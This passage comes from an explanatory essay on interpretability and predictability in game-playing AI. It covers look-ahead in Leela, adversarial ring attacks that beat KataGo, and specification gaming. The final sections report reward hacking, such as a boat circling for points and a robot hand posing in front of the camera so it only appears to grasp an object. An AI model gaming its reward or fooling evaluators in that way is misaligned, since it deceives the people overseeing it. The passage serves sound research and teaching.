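where *s*′ runs over the next positions in the tree. When the opponent is to move, the minimum replaces the maximum. If γ is 1, only the ends of the written lines count, as in a textbook search. If γ is 0, the player judges each candidate move by the position right after it and ignores the rest.

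The best-fitting γ was close to 0 for every model. A rule that ignored everything after the first move predicted the models' choices better than the full tree did. When the two disagreed, the first-move rule was right 1,236 times and the full tree 512 times. Earlier work had found the reverse for human players. With a different set of features in the score, γ rose as high as 0.44 for one model, so the deeper lines may affect the choice in a few cases.

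Chen and colleagues also cut passages out of the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again from what remained:

| What the model had left to read | How often its move changed |
|---|---|
| Everything except the final decision | 0–2% |
| Also without the discussion of the chosen move | 32–60% |
| With only the first-move passages of that discussion put back | 3–5% |
| With deeper passages put back as well | 2–4% |

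The models depended on what they had written about their chosen move, but they needed only the shallow part of their reasoning. Cutting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed their choice at most about 1% of the time.

In these models, the longer lines are usually not the reason for the move. The models may still look ahead internally. When a model describes a square as strong, it might have worked out the consequences without writing them down, and removing later sentences wouldn't affect that. Good play and written plans are both compatible with either planning or pattern use. To tell which a model is using, someone would have to change its internal representation of a later move and see whether its first move changed too, as researchers did in Sokoban.

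There is some internal evidence that language models plan, though it does not come from games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, summarises work by Lindsey and colleagues, who found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a goal for a line of text before reaching it, and that this goal shapes the words in between. Planning a single line is much less than a game requires, but it is evidence that a system trained to predict the next word can look more than one word ahead.

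## How does a chess network choose its move, and does knowing that predict the move?

Nobody has analysed a strong chess network channel by channel, as researchers did with the Sokoban planner. Chess networks are far larger, and there is more to consider in chess than in Sokoban. One approach is to look inside the network for ideas that chess players already have.

### Chess ideas inside AlphaZero

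McGrath and colleagues took some of these ideas, such as king safety and mobility, from the formula that an older version of Stockfish used to evaluate positions. They programmed 116 more. For each idea they trained separate probes at every layer of AlphaZero's network and at many points in its training. The probes could barely detect many of the ideas until about 32,000 training steps, then quickly got better at it. They typically improved from layer to layer up to about the tenth of the twenty layers, then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either choose the move or compute things that their list of ideas leaves out.

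In places, the match with human ideas got worse as AlphaZero got stronger. For example, Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read from the network during training, then harder again. In 12 of its largest errors, the probe for Stockfish's overall score rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula scores the board as it stands, so the network had probably already allowed for the capture.

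Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people don't have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction **v** in the network's activations that satisfied

**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻

at every step *t*, where **z**⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and **z**⁻ for those along a rejected one. From the directions that met these conditions they took the sparsest, in the hope that it would capture a single idea. They kept an idea only if examples of it helped another AI system to improve, and if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

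In one example, White's queen and rooks point at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep White's advantage. Knowing that AlphaZero plays to win doesn't help predict the retreat, because the rook capture is also an attempt to win.

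Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied examples of the new ideas. Afterwards they found AlphaZero's moves more often in positions that called for the same ideas. This is some evidence that learning how a network chooses its moves helps a person predict them, though it comes from four people and positions picked to illustrate the ideas. The researchers also had trouble putting the ideas into words without oversimplifying them. Their preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), lists different objectives as one reason people and AlphaZero approach chess differently, since AlphaZero is trained to evaluate the current position accurately.

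### A future move, stored on its own square

An idea such as king safety describes a position but doesn't show whether the network looks ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in Leela. The full engine has an external search that looks ahead regardless of what the network does, so they switched it off and studied only the policy network, which still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

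The network is a transformer, the design that most language models use. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares and updates them in 15 layers. A move's score depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves in the activations of the squares they involve.

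The researchers needed positions in which looking ahead was likely to matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and removed those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for those puzzles. They also removed the puzzles that Leela got wrong, because there is no obvious reason to expect a network to represent a line it misses. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

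In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count every move by either side, so the rook move is the third.

To find where Leela stored the information used to choose a move, the researchers made a copy of each position with a small change, such as one piece added or removed. They picked changes that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its activations with those from the altered copy, one square and one layer at a time.

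In the knight puzzle, the early layers were most sensitive on the square that differed between the two boards. The middle layers were most sensitive on h4, where the rook would arrive two moves after the knight's move, and the late layers on g6, where the knight was about to land.

The same happened across the whole set of puzzles. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. (The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so this would take a move from 50% to 13%.) For comparison, the researchers excluded the landing square of the first move and the square they had altered. The largest effect of patching any of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

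In a transformer, attention heads carry this information to the square of the move the network is about to play. Each head has a number for every pair of squares, which sets how much information moves from one square to the other. Leela has 360 heads with 4,096 such numbers each, or about 1.5 million in total.

One attention head, which the researchers labelled L12H12, often moved information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the example, this would be from h4 to g6. A single number in the head controls how much information passes between those two squares. When the researchers set it to zero, the correct move's log-odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had much less effect.

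Other heads seem to compute what a future move would achieve. The researchers found 22 whose attention followed the moves of a knight, 27 a bishop's and 29 a rook's. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from reading from the rook's landing square, so that the network couldn't use information about what the rook would do there. In 60% of the puzzles they tested this way, the log-odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

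Finally, they trained a probe to predict the landing square of the third move, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

The patching and the blocked heads show that the network uses information about the future move, which the probe doesn't show, but they don't show how the network finds that move. Jenner and colleagues also looked at only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares several. Because they kept only puzzles that Leela solved, they couldn't have found a case in which it looked ahead correctly and then played a different move.

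### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh is the player's own fourth move, counting the one about to be played. Probes predicted its landing square only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy fell with each move further ahead. Patching suggested that the fifth move often influences the choice of the first.

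How much it does so depends on the type of position. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, especially if the line ends in checkmate. If the line doesn't end in checkmate, another head in the same layer plays a larger part. In puzzles where the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head stood out. This limits the earlier result somewhat, because the opponent recaptured on the same square in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, up from 47% before they filtered them. The effects they measured were weaker in the rest.

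Cruz also found 609 puzzles with two good lines where Leela was almost evenly split between them. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This shouldn't happen if the network had settled on a single line early. The later moves of both lines seem to count for or against the moves that lead to them, as they would in a search.

Cruz doesn't claim to settle whether the network is planning or doing elaborate pattern matching. L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at moves one to three or three to five. This could be a general step in a look-ahead procedure or a learned pattern that happens to apply at several points in a line.

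### A missed mate in one

Even if Leela can look several moves ahead, it can miss checkmate on the next move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position where this happens to a newer and stronger Leela network playing without search. White can checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7.

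To trace why the network chooses a move, Lin and colleagues trained a replacement for each of its components. Each replacement approximates the original calculation using only a few active features at a time. A person can label many of these features, with labels such as "own pawn here" or "an enemy rook covers this square". The researchers then weakened or copied individual features and measured the effect on each move.

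The network did encode the facts it needed for the mate. Three features carried information about the bishop's control of h7 across the board from d3, and when the researchers strongly suppressed them, the probability of the queen move fell to 0.7%. The network also encoded the fact that Black's rook didn't protect h7. When the researchers copied the "covered by a rook" feature onto that square, the move's probability fell to 9.3%.

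The obstacle was White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. With the pawn removed, the network gave the queen move 91.7%. With the pawn in place but the feature that detected it switched off, the network gave the move 90.6%.

Lin and colleagues think that the pawn makes the network overestimate its safety, so that it overvalues defence and misses the win. The evidence that the pawn feature matters is very good, but their explanation of why is less certain because the intermediate steps they tested had small effects. Suppressing one feature that links the pawn to the queen's safety raised the probability of the mating move by 3.6 percentage points, and imitating a new threat on g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Both effects are far too small to explain the jump from 29% to 91%.

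### Reading a move from every layer

One odd position might be an isolated case. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek looked systematically for such failures in the network where Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead.

The researchers used the logit lens. Each layer of a transformer adds something to a running internal state, and normally only the final state reaches the policy head. The researchers zeroed out everything the later layers would add, kept the rescaling that Leela applies in each layer, and passed the unfinished state to the policy head. This gave a full list of move probabilities for each layer, as though the network had stopped there.

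Because an unfinished state might produce nonsense, the researchers tested these readouts by having them play chess against each other. Their ratings rose from 351 for the input alone to 993 at layer 5, barely changed until layer 10 (1082), then climbed steeply to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the complete network. (Numbering starts at 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.) In a typical puzzle, early readouts favour capturing pieces, later ones favour checks, and the right move may rank first only near the end.

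Sometimes it comes out on top and then disappears. In one puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen and force checkmate on the following move. The readouts gave these probabilities:

| Readout after | Queen takes f1, forcing mate | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.01% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
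| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The network moves the queen to c8, a quiet retreat in a position that is lost unless Black finds the mate. Yet its own value head, given the position after each move, rates Black's chance of winning at 99.8% for the capture and 0.3% for the retreat.

Sandmann and colleagues call such cases forgotten puzzles. They applied the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues, but kept puzzles that some earlier layer solved and the final output didn't. They also required the complete network to find the rest of the winning line with confidence once the first move had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed the filters and were solved by the network. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

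With 15 readouts per puzzle, some will show the right move by luck. In the example, the queen capture leads from layer 0, long before any look-ahead could have happened, probably because the early layers favour captures. But luck is a harder explanation to accept for the 3,781 puzzles in which the right move was still on top at layer 13. In 63.4% of all the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still on top after the last layer's attention step, and was displaced in the one calculation that remained.

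### Is the look-ahead still working?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles to check the obvious explanation, that Leela's look-ahead fails in these positions. The correct move still has some probability in the final output, so they could measure whether damaging the look-ahead reduced that probability further.

The network did look ahead in the forgotten puzzles, in much the same way as in puzzles it solves. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. In the mate above, setting the single number in L12H12 to zero cut the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes identified the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. The researchers found signs of look-ahead in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test, using the effect of patching a random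 square as the standard.

Look-ahead might be present without causing layer 13 to get the answer right. To check this, the researchers took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and layer 13 still preferred the correct move. Cutting the one connection in L12H12 made layer 13 stop preferring the correct move in 29.9% of them, while cutting the most active other connection in the same head did so in 5.8%. Cutting the first connection together with the matching one in a second head did so in 44.4%.

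These are minimum figures, because the information can also travel by other routes. Still, in more than half of the puzzles, nobody has shown that layer 13 needed look-ahead to find the move. So the claim that the network computes the answer and then drops it is well supported for a good share of the forgotten puzzles, but only likely for the rest.

### A late turn towards safety

In 87.3% of the puzzles where the network forgets the correct move, the winning line involves a sacrifice. Most of the forgotten moves are checks or captures, and the network replaces them with quiet moves 68.3% of the time.

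Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play and measured it with Stockfish's old formulas. Let *c*(*s*) be the score of a position *s* for some concept, such as the safety of one's own king, and let *s*ₘ be the position after move *m*. If the readout at layer ℓ gives that move the probability πℓ(*m*), then the layer's preference for the concept is

Δ*c*ℓ = Σₘ πℓ(*m*) · [*c*(*s*ₘ) − *c*(*s*)]

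For each layer, one can calculate how much a concept, such as king safety, would change on average if a player picked moves at random with that layer's probabilities. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

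The timing is consistent with caution causing the forgetting but doesn't prove it. So the researchers steered the network at layer 13, just before the solution usually disappears, to give less weight to the opponent's threats. They chose the steering direction from positions in ordinary games and its strength from a general set of 10,000 puzzles. With both fixed, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

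On the general set, the same change raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before, but failed 129 that it had solved. Changes in random directions helped much less.

However, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that *no* layer had solved, where the network had no earlier solution to recover. The winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice, so part of the gain may come from making the network more likely to play risky moves.

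Another experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The researchers steered the network at layer 2 towards attacking the enemy king, then tracked the probability of the correct move through the later layers. If steering worked by helping the network find better moves, the correct move should have become more likely early on. Instead, its probability stayed close to normal through the middle of the network, and about three quarters of the improvement appeared in the final layer. This is what one would expect if steering mainly weakened whatever displaces the correct move.

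They also considered whether their "safety" directions were just directions against captures and checks. Concepts that separated these moves more sharply tended to steer better. But three of the four safety concepts steered better than this could explain, and reducing concern for the opponent's threats stood out the most.

### What the objective asked for

Leela's policy network, like AlphaZero's, learns to imitate a search, not to solve puzzles. Perhaps the search would also have chosen the quiet moves, and the network was following its specified objective exactly.

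Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search from Leela's training, with its original settings, on each forgotten puzzle. They recorded how the search divided its visits between the moves, which is what the network would have had to match. On average, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

They also computed the loss that training would have assigned on these positions, where lower is better. It was 2.22 for the final output and 1.72 for the readout at layer 13, so by this measure the network would have done better if it had stopped one layer earlier.

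In each of the 8,648 cases, someone who knew the objective would have wrongly predicted that the network would play the winning move. Someone who knew that the network had learned to look ahead, and that its look-ahead worked in that position, would have made the same wrong prediction with even more confidence.

The researchers think the positions probably never came up in training, so the last layer could handle them badly without lowering the training score. In ordinary play, the last layer is very useful. The complete network is rated about 600 points above the layer 13 readout, which by the Elo formula corresponds to a score of about 97% against it. Avoiding risky-looking moves is presumably right in most games, so training was unlikely to remove this tendency because of rare exceptions.

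### Does knowing about the caution help?

An observer could use this research to try to predict when Leela will forget. The best clue is a sacrifice, which appears in 57% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

This signal is weaker than it sounds because forgetting is uncommon. The steering results imply that the network forgets roughly 450 of the 10,000 puzzles. Among puzzles that at least one layer solves, it forgets about 10% of those with a sacrifice and about 3% of the others. An observer who knows this should be less confident when the solution is a sacrifice, but should still bet that Leela will find it.

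To predict the move better, the observer would need to know how strong the look-ahead and the caution are in that position. Nobody can yet work that out without running the network. Sandmann and colleagues don't know how the network implements its caution, and they measured it with formulas written for Stockfish. Those formulas may not match the distinctions Leela makes. Their study also sorted puzzles by what the network had already played, so it explains failures only after they happen.

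The evidence is also narrow. The researchers saw forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but ran the look-ahead and steering experiments on only one network. Lin and colleagues found a similar excess of caution in a different network, though mainly in a single position. Puzzles are also unusual chess positions. Each has only one clearly winning move, which often looks terrible at first, and the researchers filtered out every puzzle that a weaker network could solve. The 8,648 cases show that a habit can override a working algorithm, but not how often this happens in a normal game.

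### What happens when search returns

People usually run Leela with its external search, which repairs most of the damage. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average result the search has found so far after the move, *P* is the probability from the policy head, *n* counts the visits to this move, and *N* counts the visits to all moves together. The factor *c* weights the second term. If the policy head gives a move a low *P*, the search takes longer to try it. Once it does, the value head evaluates the position after the sacrifice, usually rates it as winning, and *Q* rises.

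Sandmann and colleagues gave the engine different amounts of search on the forgotten puzzles and counted how often it played the correct first move. They also tried a version in which the search took its probabilities from layer 13:

| Search budget (positions) | Guided by the final output | Guided by layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
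| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first row is zero by design, because these are the puzzles that the network gets wrong without search. With a search of 2,048 positions, an observer who knows nothing about layers or attention heads can predict very reliably that the network will play the winning move. The observer does need to know whether the search is on and how long it runs, because the same weights with the same training history choose the wrong move every time without search and almost never with 2,048 positions.

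A system that runs without such a search has nothing to correct it. Sandmann and colleagues point to studies of language models in which a middle layer held the correct answer and later layers replaced it, for example because the prompt contained false examples. They suggest that training by trial and error may not remove a habit like Leela's from a language model either. Such training strengthens attempts that reach a correct answer, so it cannot remove a habit that keeps the model from ever making one. So far this is an argument by analogy, and they call it an open question whether the same thing happens in mathematical reasoning.

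## Does a superhuman Go program play to win in every position?

In chess, a modest amount of search let Leela solve nearly all of its forgotten puzzles. In Go, researchers have found positions where a far longer search still picks the losing move. The program is KataGo, an open-source engine that David Wu published in 2019 and trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo plays better than any human once its search makes 128 visits per move. They trained two opponents that beat it almost every time, though both lose to amateurs.

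### How a game of Go ends

Players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then gets a point for every stone on the board and for every empty point that only its own stones enclose.

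A stone deep in enemy territory is often "dead", meaning its owner can't save it from capture. People usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, instead of capturing them. The Tromp-Taylor rules, which many programs use, have no such step, so a dead stone still on the board at the end counts like any other, and the empty area around it may score for nobody. KataGo's version of these rules removes dead stones automatically, but only from areas surrounded by stones that can no longer be captured.

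### Winning by passing

Wang and colleagues trained a small network against a frozen copy of KataGo. The network learned only from its own side of the games, and its search took the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy head. It therefore learned to beat KataGo in particular rather than to play Go well. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

This first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. The adversary secures one corner and leaves stones scattered through the much larger area that KataGo controls. KataGo could capture those stones but passes instead, and the adversary then passes to end the game. The adversary wins because its corner counts in full and much of KataGo's area doesn't count with enemy stones still in it.

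KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move on the board, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. Its predicted margin of victory averaged about 135 points, even though one pass would make it lose by 86.

Some Go players said that passing was sensible and not a real failure, because under human rules the dead stones would be removed and KataGo would win easily. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that the network receives the scoring rules as an input. KataGo had also trained with the rules they used at least as often as with any other set. A commenter in the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* adds that KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules is closer to human rules than the plain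 version, though the difference affects only decisions about passing.

The reply succeeds for the specified objective, because KataGo's training had rewarded it for winning under the rules by which it lost. It is less clear whether the reply succeeds for the intended objective, because Wu also wanted a program that people would enjoy playing, and people find it tiresome when an opponent plays on in a finished game.

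A better objection is that hardly anyone uses KataGo without search, and a very small search is enough to prevent this mistake. The adversary won 88% of games when KataGo used 8 visits per move, 8% at 16 visits and none at 32. Search can reach the position after both players have passed, where the result comes from the rules instead of the value head's estimate.

### The ring

Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while a pass could still change the result. The first adversary lost every game against this version. They then trained a second adversary against it, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and this one wins in a completely different way.

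In a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. At move 20, the adversary starts a square group of four stones that any good player would call dead. KataGo surrounds it. From move 74, the adversary slowly builds a wall around KataGo's surrounding stones, which by now form a closed ring around the four. If the adversary fills the ring's last liberty, it captures the whole ring and KataGo loses.

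KataGo has plenty of time to prevent this. The usual way is to capture the small group inside, which gives the ring room to live. In this game KataGo could have saved the ring at any point until move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it played elsewhere.

The adversary won 95.7% of its games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Against the standard version, it won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, a search that takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet on a public Go server the adversary ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. An Elo rating gives each player a single number, so it can't represent a circle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

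People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on that server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone.

### Why search doesn't rescue it

For most of a game that KataGo is losing, its value head estimates a better than 99% chance of winning. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

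This is probably why search helps so much less here than it did in chess, where Leela's value head evaluated the position as winning as soon as the search tried the right move. KataGo's value head misjudges the ring for most of the moves leading up to the capture, so the search has to read almost to the capture before it gets an accurate evaluation.

Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions, each the last moment at which KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But these positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary. The final version had trained against longer searches, and its traps took about two moves longer to spring. In five positions from its games against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

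### Inside the network

To find where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that one contained a complete ring and the other a broken ring. The difference barely affected the score and did not change the best move or the safety of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

They compared the network's activations on each pair. At layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board, and no earlier layer showed anything comparable. When the ring was already broken in both positions, moving a stone had no such effect. The same channels changed most in a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions.

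These channels respond to rings, but that doesn't prove they cause the mistake. The researchers compared activations without patching them, and the retrained network began to diverge from the old one several layers before these channels. The channels may only register an error that the network has already made.

Wu has suggested that the error might come from counting the same liberties several times when a group forms a ring. Information about a group spreads through the network from point to point, and in a ring it can travel all the way round without the network detecting this. The network would then judge the ring to be very safe. This fits KataGo's overconfidence, but nobody has traced the calculation.

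KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, isn't the cause of its weakness to ring attacks, or at least not the only one. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program from scratch using a transformer, which can link distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players but still lost 78% of its games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never have a reason to build rings or attack them.

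### Retraining against the attack

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 6% of its games even when KataGo played without search. But when researchers trained the adversary further against the new networks, it started winning again:

| Retrained KataGo network | New ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits | With a longer search |
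|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Wang and colleagues ran the tests in the first row, and Tseng and colleagues ran the rest. Each attack had a different amount and kind of training, so the rising numbers don't mean that KataGo was getting easier to beat.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring. KataGo gives away two stones when it would then need to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. It does this even though the network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but worked less well against longer searches.

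They then alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. Each new KataGo soon beat the adversary it had trained against, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against the last KataGo at 65,536 visits. The rings in these attacks differed in size, place and the shape of the stones inside, which hardly matters to a person defending against them. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning to defend against rings in general. The final KataGo was also weaker in ordinary games, losing about two thirds of them to the network it had started from.

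KataGo has kept improving since then. Its training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and the project has since released its own transformer network. The new design misreads fewer complicated fights, according to *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. Neither source reports a test against newly trained attacks. The earlier transformer was still vulnerable, so the switch to a transformer is no reason to assume that the problem is gone. Whether today's KataGo would lose to a new ring attack remains an open question.

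KataGo is still much stronger than people in ordinary play. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that when Shin, the world's strongest professional, played it in 2026, the organisers gave him two extra stones and more time to make the match roughly even. Pelrine, by contrast, had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it extra stones.

### A failure of skill, or a limit to the description?

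There is a strong case that KataGo is trying to win throughout and is simply mistaken about the ring. Its value head predicts a win while it ignores the danger, and the prediction collapses once the capture is close enough for it to see. More search often leads it to the move that saves the ring. Wu could also protect it against a given attack by adding positions to its training, without changing what it was rewarded for. A system that had learned the wrong goal would use its skill to get something else, and nobody can name anything that KataGo gains by losing the ring.

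In Dennett's terms, one would attribute to KataGo the goal of winning and a false belief that the ring is safe. Together, these predict its play rather well, because it will leave the ring alone and collect points elsewhere.

On the other reading, "it plays to win" only ever summarised KataGo's behaviour in positions like those of self-play. People based the claim on its results in ordinary games, where rings are rare. In those games a high value from the value head goes with a real chance of winning, so nobody has to ask which of them KataGo pursues. With a ring on the board, a high value no longer reliably means a real chance of winning, and KataGo follows the value head.

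Wu had found a milder case before the attacks. In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, Wu writes that self-play makes a program very good at ordinary games, but that modern programs all failed one unusual Go problem. Wu also describes training KataGo specifically on that problem. The word "superhuman" is similarly limited to ordinary games. The 2023 online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* disputes the word, arguing that strong human players can beat the strongest programs.

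For KataGo with its search on, the first reading explains the losses better. Whenever the search reaches the end of a game, it uses the actual result instead of the value head's estimate. This rule is part of the hand-written program and ties the search to winning in every position, however strange. With unlimited search, KataGo would never make this mistake.

But the second reading is more useful for forecasting. An observer can't predict that KataGo will ignore the ring without already knowing about its false belief, which neither its objective nor its rating would show. Professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Anyone who relied on "it plays to win" would have predicted a KataGo win in nearly every game it lost.

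The second reading also fits the passing attack. KataGo was playing without search, so it could not look ahead to see how its moves would affect the result. It relied only on what it had learned in self-play, where passing had presumably been safe in positions that looked this clearly won.

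## What happens when the written objective is not the intended one?

KataGo's training rewarded winning, which was most of what Wu wanted, so a badly written objective didn't cause its losses to the ring. Most tasks don't have a definition of success as clear as the one in Go's rules, so designers reward something they can measure instead. A system may then score well on that measure while failing at what the designers wanted, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

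### The boat in the lagoon

In 2016 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course in the normal way.

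Someone who had added up the points available in the lagoon could have predicted this. The specified objective was to collect points, and the agent did that very well. An observer who expected it to race would have been wrong about almost everything it did.

The researchers had expected the agent to race because they assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the course, and they had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games. Human play had given them no reason to doubt this, since nearly all players try to finish the course whether or not that earns the most points. The researchers knew what the agent would maximise, but expected it to do so as a person would.

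### Blocks, legs and a camera

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues report collecting about 60 such cases. They attribute the boat race case to reward shaping, the practice of giving some reward along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward. One way to avoid this is to reward changes in a measure of progress, so that a boat that circles back to its starting point gains nothing overall.

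Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. The reward measured one consequence of stacking and left out others, such as the red block being above the blue one.

A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designer had not realised that the simulator's physics allowed this movement.

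In a third case, people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The reward came from human judgement instead of a hand-written formula, but people could base their judgements only on what the camera showed.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers usually make such assumptions without realising it, because the missing detail never occurs to them. A better learning algorithm can also expose a flaw by finding an intricate solution that a weaker one would have missed. Vinge's principle applies here too, since the designer would have to search the possibilities as well as the system does to foresee every loophole.

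An unexpected solution can be a good one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, surprised experts with a move in its second game against Lee Sedol, and people admired the move because the designers wanted the program to win. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to separate a brilliant solution from a loophole, so the judgement depends on knowing what the designers intended.

### When is a simplified reward safe?

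Each of these older examples has an obvious fix in hindsight, but they leave open whether a careful designer could write a simplified reward that no amount of training would turn against the intended goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this question precise by comparing a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward used in its place.

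Let *J*₁(π) be the total true reward that a policy π can expect, and *J*₂(π) the total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

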